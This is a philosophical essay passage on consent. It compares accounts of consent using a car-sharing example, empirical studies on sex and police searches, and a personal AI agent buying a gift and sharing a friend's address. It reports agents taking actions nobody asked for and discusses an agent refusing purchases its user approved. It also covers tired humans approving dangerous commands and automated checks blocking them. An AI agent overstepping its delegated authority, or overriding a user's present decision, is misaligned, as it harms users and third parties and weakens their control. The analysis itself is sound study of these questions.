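The calculation assumed that the checks are independent, so an unwilling owner who said yes is no more likely than any other unwilling owner to leave a key. Both checks should depend on willingness, but among people with the same attitude, the result of one should not predict the result of the other.

That is a strong assumption, because an owner who said yes to seem generous has the same reason to leave a key. Suppose 80% of the 40 unwilling owners who said yes leave a key, instead of 20%. The check then removes only 8 false permissions while blocking 81 willing owners, so it does more good than harm only if a false permission is more than ten times as bad as a false refusal.

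In the extreme case, the organiser does the second check by looking up the recorded answer again. All 580 owners pass, leaving 540 correct permissions and 40 false ones, as before, because the second check adds no information about anyone's willingness. Showing someone the same approval prompt twice may add almost none.

A good second check therefore has to fail for different reasons from the first. Asking people to repeat a yes will catch most of the ones they gave by accident, but very few of the ones they gave to please the person asking. To catch those, it would be better to let people answer someone else in private.

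### Willing but silent

The 60 owners who were willing but never replied are a problem for everyone who wants to borrow a car. On the mental-state account, all 60 have consented, and the organiser has failed to detect it. On the hybrid account, none of them consented, because none expressed their willingness, so the organiser had no consent to detect.

The next table counts mistakes about consent rather than willingness. It treats the spoken yes as the only expression and the key only as evidence.

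| Account | Owners who consent | Errors when relying on yes alone | Errors when requiring yes and key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-state | 600 | 40 loans without consent, 60 consents missed | 8 loans without consent, 141 consents missed |
| Hybrid | 540 | 40 loans without consent | 8 loans without consent, 81 consents missed |
| Performative | 580 | None | 113 consents missed |

A test that relies on a yes makes 60 fewer errors on the hybrid account than on the mental-state account. But the same people are still without a car, and the same owners would still have been happy to lend one. Anyone who compares two consent procedures should therefore count a false refusal whenever a procedure treats a willing person as refusing, whichever definition of consent they accept. Otherwise a procedure could lower its error count by making it harder to say yes, since willing people who did not say yes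 would not count as having consented.

The accounts also suggest different remedies. On a mental-state theory, the organiser could help the 60 by finding better evidence of what they want. A hybrid theory would require the organiser to give the owners another chance to answer, or an easier way to do so, because even Renzo's imagined device for detecting waivers would not be enough.

On the performative account, the key check can only make a test of consent less accurate, because the 32 unwilling owners it stops have all consented. A performative theorist might still want the check out of kindness, to spare people the consequences of an answer they regret.

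### What people feel and what they express

The percentages in the example are invented. Psychologists have tried to measure how closely real attitudes and expressions match, mostly in research on sex. In 2014 Kristen Jozkowski and colleagues published two questionnaires for this purpose. The Internal Consent Scale covers five groups of feelings: physical response, safety and comfort, arousal, agreement or wanting, and readiness. The External Consent Scale covers what people did to show willingness, from asking aloud to not resisting.

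Willis, Jozkowski and colleagues (2021) report in *Assessing the Within-Person Variability of Internal and External Sexual Consent* that the original research found weak to moderate correlations between the feelings and every active form of communication, but no correlation between any of the feelings and passive behaviour, such as not resisting.

For their own study, the researchers sent 113 adults three short surveys a day for 28 days and collected reports of 1,189 sexual encounters. On average, participants rated their feelings of consent at 8.7 out of 10 and their active communication at 5.4. The correlation between the two was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. A pilot reported in *Developing Valid and Feasible Measures of Sexual Consent for Experience Sampling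 Methodology* had found a correlation of 0.54, or about 29% of the variation, but its significance level implies a sample of only about 30 encounters.

The correlation may be low partly because nearly everyone in the larger study felt highly willing, and a correlation tends to be small when one measure hardly varies. Most participants were in committed relationships, and the study took place during the restrictions of spring 2020. Someone can also be entirely willing and say little about it. The result suggests that people do not communicate in proportion to how willing they feel, but it is not evidence that they often say yes while unwilling. It is therefore more relevant to the 60 silent owners than to the 40 insincere ones.

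The study also found that differences between the same person's encounters accounted for about 55% of the variation in feelings and 72% of the variation in communication. This gives some support to Keiser's point that past acceptance does not establish present willingness, even in a long relationship like Mona and Lisa's.

Willis, Murray and Jozkowski (2021), in *Sexual Consent in Committed Relationships*, also studied whether partners recognised each other's signals. They seated 37 couples at separate computers and asked both partners about their most recent encounter. In the 28 couples who gave usable answers about the same occasion, people's feelings were not significantly associated with the signals they reported using. Partners were right 73% of the time about whether the other had used explicit words, but only 55% of the time about verbal hints, which is little better than guessing.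 With 56 people, the study could easily have missed a modest association. Partners who misidentified a signal may still have judged willingness correctly, since most participants said they also relied on facts about the relationship.

These studies cover only encounters that people considered consensual, so they cannot show how often unwilling people give signs of willingness. Moyano, Hidalgo-Muñoz and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Examining Internal and External Consent in Consensual and Non-Consensual Contexts in Women*, a survey of 764 women in Spain. Of these women, 512 described a consensual experience and 252 a non-consensual one. On a scale from 1 to 4, feelings of agreement averaged 3.92 in the first group and 1.47 in the second.

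| Behaviour | Consensual | Non-consensual |
|---|---|---|
| Used verbal cues, such as asking or expressing interest | 85% | 9% |
| Did not resist | 66% | 42% |
| Did not say no or push the partner away | 56% | 42% |
| Did not say anything | 31% | 47% |

We can replace the invented rates in the example with these. With 600 willing and 400 unwilling people, relying on verbal cues would give 510 correct permissions and 36 false ones. Relying on the absence of a "no" or a push would give 336 correct and 168 false, so a third of the permissions would be mistaken. The absence of a refusal hardly distinguishes the two groups, and complete silence is more common in the non-consensual one.

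The comparison is rough because the women who described consensual sex reported their latest encounter, while the others reported the non-consensual one they remembered best. Moyano and colleagues also note that the scales were not designed for non-consensual experiences and leave out feelings such as fear and actions such as saying no. *Dual Measures of Sexual Consent* found that, among 610 undergraduates, the internal scale worked well, but the external scale's "no response" items, which cover silence, were only weakly related to the factor they were supposed to measure. Still, the gap between words and passivity in the Spanish data is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

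### Saying yes to a search

The most striking evidence outside research on sex comes from requests to search people's belongings. American police can search someone without a warrant or any grounds for suspicion if the person voluntarily agrees. In a study reported in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019), an experimenter asked 103 students to unlock their phones and hand them over, to be taken out of the room "to check for some things". All but three complied. Of another 100 students who only imagined the request, 28% said they would hand over their phones, and 14% said a reasonable person would.

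If the imagined answers show what students really want, about 72% were unwilling, and nearly all of them must have handed over their phones anyway. The share of unwilling people who say yes would then rise from the 10% in the car example to roughly 96%, and a yes would be almost useless as evidence of willingness.

That reading is probably too pessimistic. People who misjudge what they would do may also misjudge how much they would mind. Some of those who complied may have acquiesced in Westen's sense, preferring a moment without their phone to an awkward conversation. Sommers and Bohns found that people who faced the request felt less free to refuse (an average of 3.3 on a seven-point scale) than those who imagined it expected to feel (4.1), but they did not measure whether people were willing. In a second experiment, however, 17 of the 91 students who handed over an unlocked phone thought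 that a reasonable person would have refused, which suggests that at least some acted against their own judgement.

The gap between prediction and behaviour is well supported. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, Sommers and Bohns (2024) asked to read people's browser histories, and 92% agreed, compared with 27% who predicted that they would. The gap also appeared when they asked to search bags, and in a more representative sample whose members could earn money for accurate predictions. This is a difficulty for Stubbs's test, which depends on predicting what someone would say if asked. People seem to predict this poorly, and those who unexpectedly say yes may do so more because they were asked than because they are willing.

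The second phone experiment also tested a safeguard. The experimenter told half of the 105 students who faced the request that they could refuse without losing their payment. Of those students, 81% knew that refusing carried no penalty, compared with 30% of the others. But compliance fell only from 90% to 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size, and the students who were told did not feel significantly freer to refuse.

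Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons, not because they lack information. Earlier research by Bohns and others found that people agree less often when a request comes by email or flyer than when it comes in person. Sommers and Bohns therefore suggest testing whether more people would refuse if they could tick "no" in private. They expect a written form to make little difference if the person asking stands there waiting for it.

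Their suggestion amounts to a search for an independent check. Suppose social pressure leads 60% of the unwilling car owners to say yes, which is 240 owners instead of 40. A second check that is unaffected by the pressure and keeps the original pass rates would remove 192 false permissions and block 81 willing owners. It would be worthwhile even if a false refusal were twice as bad as a false permission. A check made under the same pressure might remove hardly any false permissions. A second check is therefore most useful where pressure is strong, but an independent one is also hardest to find there.

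### When consent ends

So far each owner has had a single attitude and given a single answer. But people change their minds, and a hybrid theory has an odd consequence when they do. Suppose that on Monday Ruth sincerely agrees to let Daniel take her car on Friday. On Wednesday she decides against it but tells nobody. Let W(t) mean that she is willing at time t, and E(t) that she has said yes and has not taken it back by then. If both conditions must persist, it follows that:

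1. Ruth consents at t if and only if W(t) and E(t).
2. So she does not consent at t if either W(t) or E(t) is false.
3. From Wednesday, W(t) is false, although E(t) is still true.
4. So from Wednesday she no longer consents, and Daniel cannot tell.

Ruth needs both conditions to give consent, and losing either one ends it. On a disjunctive account, consent ends only when both are gone. In the table, the initial yes is sincere, and the disjunctive account has a mental-state core.

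| What Ruth does next | Mental-state | Performative | Hybrid | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silently changes her mind | Ends | Continues | Ends | Continues |
| Takes back her yes while still willing | Continues | Ends | Ends | Continues |
| Changes her mind and says so | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends |

The hybrid account gives the consent-giver the most ways to withdraw consent, which is attractive if the main aim is to protect her. It also means her consent can end without Daniel being able to tell. He can be excused for driving off on Friday, but he still takes the car without her consent.

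Dougherty, in *Fickle Consent*, asks why people can take back consent when they cannot take back a promise. In one of his cases, Bethany has said he may cross her lawn. She then wrongly blames him when her garden gnome disappears, and withdraws the offer. He may not cross, even though he knows she will later say crossing would have been fine. He argues that an appeal to autonomy does not explain this, because a person bound by her own past decision still governs herself. He thinks the better explanation is that following a rule that present dissent overrides past consent serves people's interests.

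Bethany both changes her mind and says so, and Dougherty leaves open which of the two matters. But if a rule must be justified by serving people's interests, silent withdrawal is harder to defend than spoken withdrawal, because recipients can obey a rule to stop when someone says stop but not a rule to stop when someone silently reconsiders. Bolinger makes a related demand when she compares consent with public law, which should not change in ways no one can notice.

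A hybrid theorist could avoid the problem by requiring willingness only when Ruth gives her consent, which would then last until she took it back aloud. Daniel would still have her consent on Friday, but the account would be performative after Monday. Someone who thinks Ruth's willingness is part of consent has to explain why it stops mattering before Daniel takes the car.

A theorist who accepts silent withdrawal must still explain what makes an attitude persist. A patient under general anaesthetic is not thinking about her operation, but she has not withdrawn consent by losing consciousness. Willingness must therefore include a standing decision that she has not reversed. Some reversals may not count. Dougherty considers a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then, in pain and fear, begs the surgeon to stop. He finds it plausible that the surgeon may continue, because her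 dissent is not "well-formed". If losing either willingness or its expression were enough to end consent, hers would have ended, since she is no longer willing and has said so. A hybrid theorist who agrees with Dougherty therefore needs a further condition on what counts as losing either element.

The laws discussed earlier differ on whether a silent change of mind can end consent. Under Canadian criminal law it can, because the willingness has to be present at the time of the activity. European data protection law treats withdrawal as an action. IAPP's *When withdrawal cannot be effectively exercised* adds that consent may be questionable from the start if much of the processing's effect would continue after withdrawal.

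Silent changes of mind also make an old yes less reliable as evidence. Suppose the car scheme treats each yes as permanent, and 2% of the owners who are still willing silently change their minds each week. After ten weeks, about 99 of the original 540 are no longer willing. With the 40 who never were, they make up nearly a quarter of the 580 owners on the list, though every recorded answer is the same as on the first day. Requiring owners to leave a key in a lockbox that Saturday would catch many of them, because whether they leave one depends on what they want now.

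## Applying both conditions to automated agents

The car-sharing organiser dealt with one request per owner and could phone anyone whose answer seemed doubtful. A personal AI agent, a program that reads someone's messages and acts through their accounts, may need permission for dozens of actions a day, often while that person is busy or asleep.

Suppose Ruth uses an agent that can read her email and pay with her card. It finds a message in which Daniel mentions his knee operation, and it proposes sending him a $40 plant. The florist needs his home address, which Daniel emailed to Ruth last year when he invited her to dinner.

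Commercial agents already work much like this. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes the company's account of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His Dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. The agent inferred what he wanted, and he then expressed it by approving.

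### Whose consent the agent needs

The agent needs Ruth's consent to spend her money. The attitude and the expression both have to be hers, as they did when Daniel asked for the car, but here the recipient of her consent is a program. If a program cannot owe duties, then the company that runs it wrongs Ruth when the agent spends her money without permission.

Ruth's approval does not settle whether the agent may share Daniel's address. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) treats as open the question of whose consent governs an agent's effects on people who never dealt with it.

 

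On a hybrid account, Daniel himself must be willing and must express that willingness. Ruth can only pass on his consent. He may already have given it by emailing his address, since people who tell a friend where they live usually expect the friend to use the address for letters and deliveries. By convention, then, his email may permit sharing the address with the florist. It does not if he has moved to get away from a former partner and asked his friends to keep the address private.

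An agent working from someone's inbox can hardly avoid other people's information. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, Privacy International discusses an OpenAI demonstration in which an agent consults a user's calendar and email. It asks what happens to the data of the user's family and employer.

The agent may also have to give consent to others on Ruth's behalf. It must accept the florist's terms of sale to complete the order, and the page has a box to tick if Ruth agrees to receive the florist's advertising. By approving the purchase, Ruth gives the agent a privilege, in Hohfeld's sense, to spend her money. If she also lets it accept terms, she gives it a power, because it can then change what she owes the florist.

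*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that an AI agent exercises the entitlements of its principal, the person it represents, and has none of its own. It also argues that exceeding the authority the agent has been given is wrongdoing. *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly defines the right to use such an agent as revocable and limited in scope, with the account holder remaining the party to the contract.

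If the agent only represents Ruth, any attitude of its own is irrelevant. But Ruth has never read the florist's fourteenth clause, so she has no attitude towards it. Westen's notion of acquiescence includes being content to leave a decision to someone else. A hybrid theorist can therefore hold that Ruth is willing for the agent to accept ordinary terms for a small purchase, and that she expressed this when she set it up. The agent's tick then passes on her consent. If the agent also ticks the advertising box, which she never left to its discretion, both her willingness and her expression of it are missing.

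American contract law gives the florist more protection than this. *Anumati* (2026), which proposes a way to record what agents agree to, notes that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a contract formed by an electronic agent binds the human principal even if the principal is unaware of it. Ruth therefore bears much of the risk that her agent presumes too much. A tick that she knows nothing about is less likely to count as consent under European data protection law, which defines consent as an indication of the person's own wishes.

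### What the agent can check

The most direct evidence is an explicit approval, which ChatGPT Wallet requires when it lets Dots make purchases. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that users review the items and the total, choose a card and approve with a security check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. The fingerprint makes it likely that Ruth herself approved the plant, but she could still have done so without reading the total.

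Ruth can also give standing instructions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for connected apps, though not every account or app offers all of them:

- always ask;
- allow the agent to read, but ask before it changes anything;
- allow low-risk actions;
- allow all supported actions.

OpenAI lists purchases and the sharing of sensitive personal information among the actions that may need further review. Under the third setting, the agent might therefore still ask Ruth about buying the plant and sharing Daniel's address. Ruth is the right person to ask about the purchase, but not about sharing the address.

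A signed payment mandate turns an instruction into something a shop can verify. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical specification for purchases by AI agents, defines a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. If Ruth is present, she sees the final order and signs both. If she is not, the process has four steps:

1. Ruth signs open mandates that set limits on the purchase, perhaps a plant for under $50.
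2. The agent finds a plant and signs closed mandates for that particular order with its own key.
3. The agent sends the florist and the payment companies the mandates that each of them needs.
4. They verify the signatures and reject the order if it breaks any of Ruth's limits.

The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. It also prohibits the agent from reusing an open mandate unless the first attempt was rejected, so that it cannot buy five plants on one permission.

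The AP2 website distinguishes whether a user gave an agent authority for a purchase from whether the agent's request reflects what the user really intended. Mandates are good evidence of authority, but they are evidence of intent only as far as Ruth's limits match what she wants. If she learns on Tuesday that plants make Daniel sneeze, the mandate she signed on Monday still permits the purchase until it expires. In a dispute, according to AP2, the signed records are evidence of what the user "saw", which falls short of showing what she wanted. Neither mandate records anything about Daniel's consent.

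*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a broader credential that would let third parties verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, whom it represents and what it may do. This credential would also show the florist what Ruth had expressed, but not whether she was inwardly willing.

The agent's remaining option is to use Ruth's messages, past purchases and earlier answers to predict what she wants. Unlike an approval or a mandate, a prediction doesn't require Ruth to have said anything about the plant.

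### How much an approval is worth

Claude Code is a program that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its requests for permission to take individual actions, but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents. Most individual commands are probably safe, so the 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But users evidently object more often when they can see what the steps are for.

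Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not risking their own files, which may explain some of the low overall rate. The low stakes do not explain the decline, because they were the same throughout. Repetition is a plausible cause, but testers who reached 50 requests may simply have been the quickest to click. The study also supported Anthropic's commercial decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check.

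In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and they wrote fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period. Yu and colleagues suspect habit, but they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved. If it did, approving more of it would be reasonable. Reviewers also still withheld approval most of the time, so it was far from automatic.

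The study closest to Ruth's situation is Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent as it handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. A second saw only the actions that an AI model had not already allowed. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

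| Action nobody had asked for | Approved when asked about every action | Approved when a standing rule said "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 67% |

People who faced all 18 requests readily accepted the phone call but mostly refused the lounge pass, so their answers were informative over a short session. The people with standing rules approved more, but the study could not establish why. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Participants in this group explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that the agent carried out.

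Those 133 approvals are not necessarily false permissions. Someone who never asked for a lounge pass may be glad of the suggestion, just as OpenAI's tester was presumably glad to send his invoice. Yan therefore asks separately whether the task called for an action and whether the participant wanted it. The evidence about what participants wanted is limited because the study involved no real money or messages. Still, in each group, roughly a quarter of outcomes conflicted with what participants had said beforehand about the same actions.

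Some people stop reading requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 user reports to problems with human review. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not explain what the command would do. For instance, a user who approves a short command that runs a script also approves whatever the script contains. On a hybrid account, a yes to such a request may express willingness for something other than what happens.

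In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that designers distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If Ruth has approved ten gifts in a row, she may like sending gifts, or she may be tired of being asked.

The difference affects how much a yes should change the agent's estimate. Suppose the agent puts the chance that Ruth wants to send the plant at 30%, and she taps "approve". If, like the car owners, she approves 90% of what she wants and 10% of what she doesn't, the chance rises to 79%. If she approves 97% of what she wants and 86% of what she doesn't, rates borrowed loosely from Anthropic's users and testers, it rises only to about 33%.

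### Predicting willingness

If approvals can be this uninformative, predictions might be a useful supplement. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in imagined situations. They built a system that predicts a person's answers from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time, rising to 94.4% when it gave only high-confidence predictions. Without the person's earlier answers, accuracy was 66.9%.

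The system predicts what people would answer, and Stubbs's test of reasonable belief also depends on what they would answer. If people grant permissions carelessly, a system trained on their answers will learn to predict careless permissions. Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much or too little.

Medicine has a longer history of inferring willingness without expression. Doctors often must decide whether to treat patients who can no longer communicate. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) explains that most people leave no written instructions, so relatives try to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. Because relatives are often wrong, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014, which would use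 surveys to estimate what people with similar characteristics want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea back to 2007.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a working prototype trained on data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped with up to 70.6% accuracy and outperformed their partners.

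Apart from accuracy, there is the objection, set out in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, that treatment should reflect a patient's own values, not correlations with age, race or income. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tried to meet it in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* with a language model trained on the patient's own writing and records.

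*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics, cites a study in which a model trained on interviews predicted people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. Other results are much weaker. In one test reported in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models built to imitate particular people predicted fewer than 60% of their choices.

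Even a perfect prediction of a patient's preferences would not show that the patient had consented. In Westen's terms, treating a prediction as permission relies on hypothetical consent, and Renzo's objection to informed guesses also applies. The argument for patient predictors is that nobody can ask the patient and that relatives guess less accurately. That argument applies to Ruth only when the agent cannot reach her.

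Earp and colleagues also discuss a proposal that combines the two kinds of evidence. A predictor would draft a person's medical instructions while that person could still correct and approve them. The draft would save people from writing instructions from scratch, and their approval would turn it into an outward expression. OpenAI's tester followed the same pattern with his invoice.

### Four rules for the plant

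The agent could combine approvals and predictions in several ways. Let A mean that Ruth approves the purchase, and let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that she is willing, based on everything except that approval.

| Rule | The agent buys the plant if |
|---|---|
| Approval only | A |
| Prediction only | p is high |
| Both | A, and p is high |
| Approval unless there is evidence of unwillingness | A, and p is not low |

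The last two rules differ when the agent knows so little that p is middling. The rule requiring both conditions then blocks the purchase, while the fourth rule allows it if Ruth has approved it. The fourth rule resembles the second clause of Bolinger's disjunctive account, under which contrary evidence can also undermine a yes.

All four rules allow the purchase when Ruth wants to send the plant, says so and has often sent Daniel gifts. The next table covers harder cases. An asterisk marks a mistake, which means the rule allows the purchase when Ruth is unwilling or blocks it when she is willing.

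| Case | Approval only | Prediction only | Both | Approval unless evidence of unwillingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth would like to send it but is on a flight and misses the request | Waits* | Buys | Waits* | Waits* |
| The agent wrongly infers that she would like to, and she has not answered | Waits | Buys* | Waits | Waits |
| She approves without noticing that the price is $400, far more than she ever spends on gifts | Buys* | Waits | Waits | Waits |
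| She deliberately approves a plant for a new neighbour, about whom the agent knows nothing | Buys | Waits* | Waits* | Buys |
| She approves a plant for a stranger because she misreads the name | Buys* | Waits | Waits | Buys* |
| After an angry exchange with Daniel, she approves a plant as a peace offering | Buys | Waits* | Waits* | Waits* |
| She approves out of habit, and the gift is typical of her | Buys* | Buys* | Buys* | Buys* |

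The agent can't tell the new neighbour from the misread name, because in both cases it has an approval and no useful history. Any rule will therefore get one of them wrong. As in the car-sharing calculation, the better rule depends on how often Ruth makes deliberate but unusual choices, how often she misreads names, and how bad each mistake would be.

None of the rules helps when Ruth approves a typical gift out of habit. Her past behaviour predicts her approval well, but both may suggest that she wants to send a plant today when she doesn't.

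For Daniel's address, A and p must concern Daniel. The approval-only rule requires asking him, which is easy but spoils the surprise. The prediction-only rule is probably accurate for most friends, but it is least reliable where a mistake would do the most harm, because a man who is hiding from someone may not say so in his emails. The fourth rule adds a safeguard for cases where a friend seems to say yes but had earlier asked Ruth in a message never to pass the address on.

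A mistake about the address is also harder to correct, because Ruth may be able to get her $40 back, but the florist will still know where Daniel lives. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that when a user withdraws consent partway through a task, other agents may carry on as if it still held, and recipients may already have stored the data.

The florist can verify Ruth's signed mandate but cannot see the agent's estimate of what she wants, and sharing that estimate would expose her private messages. The florist can therefore rely only on the outward expression of her consent, so in dealings with outsiders a two-part rule has to be applied before the agent sends the order.

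### What requiring both prevents

A two-part rule prevents the agent from buying on a guess, however confident. It also blocks many approvals that Ruth gives by mistake, such as the $400 order. People and software tend to fail differently, so a second check can catch errors that the first misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused fewer dangerous commands in longer sessions, but the automated check blocked such commands at a steady rate.

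The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only 6 that it missed. Requiring both a tester's approval and a pass from the automated check would therefore have blocked 943, far more than the tired testers blocked alone but almost no more than the automated check did.

Ruth's approval is still needed. Anthropic's check mainly flags actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and these are recognisable without knowing much about the user. An unwanted plant is not dangerous, and to detect that it is unwanted, the agent needs to know something about Ruth, who knows most about what she wants.

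The two checks are also no longer independent if the same program makes the prediction and words the request. Suppose the agent confuses Daniel with a colleague of the same name. It predicts that Ruth wants to send her friend a plant and asks her to approve "a plant for Daniel", which she does. AP2 guards against part of this problem. Its specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary, predictable software, not a language model, to display the order and obtain the user's signature. Ruth would then see the delivery address that the florist will receive.

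### What requiring both costs

Predictions that are good enough to be useful still fail often. An agent that made 200 such predictions a day at 94.4% accuracy would get about 11 wrong. Under a two-part rule, a wrong prediction can block something Ruth wants and has approved.

That is worse than a delay, because the power to consent lets people act on a whim and change their habits. When Ruth sends the peace offering, the agent's model of her is out of date, and she is the authority on whether she has forgiven Daniel. If the agent refuses to act, it gives her past behaviour priority over her present decision. Under a milder rule, the agent would say why it flagged the order ("This is ten times what you usually spend"), ask once more, and accept a second yes as final. This would catch the $400 order and allow the peace offering, but only if the agent asks rarely enough that Ruth still reads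 the question.

Companies sometimes block an action even when the user insists. Anthropic designed its automated check never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations, so a user who wants to do that has to leave the mode that uses the check or run the command themselves. Such a limit is easier to defend as a safety measure than as a judgement about what the user really wants.

To predict whether Ruth wants to send a plant, the agent also has to profile her by reading about her friendships, health and money, and it needs her consent for that too. The agent can't predict whether she is willing to be profiled without first profiling her, so this consent has to rest on something she says. Earp and colleagues acknowledge similar privacy worries, and critics have questioned whether a model trained on someone's social media posts would capture the person or only how they present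 themselves.

The objection is stronger for Daniel, who never chose to use the agent. To better predict whether he minds sharing his address, the agent would have to read more closely what he wrote to Ruth in confidence. Asking him is more reliable and less intrusive.

Finally, a rule that requires both conditions can cause harm by preventing the agent from acting. This hardly matters if a plant arrives late, but suppose Ruth is unconscious in hospital and her home insurance lapses at midnight. The agent can predict with near certainty that she would want to renew it, yet a two-part rule requires it to let the policy lapse. The approval-only rule and the fourth rule fail in the same way. American tort law allows people to act without consent in some emergencies. An agent could have a comparable exception for urgent actions that are easy to reverse, without its designers pretending that Ruth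 had consented.

Ruth could also tell the agent in advance to renew essential insurance if it cannot reach her. That would be a real expression of willingness, limited to a particular act. Judging by Yan, however, few people write such instructions when they have the chance. For spending money, 31 of the 35 participants with standing rules chose "ask", which does not help when the agent cannot reach the user.
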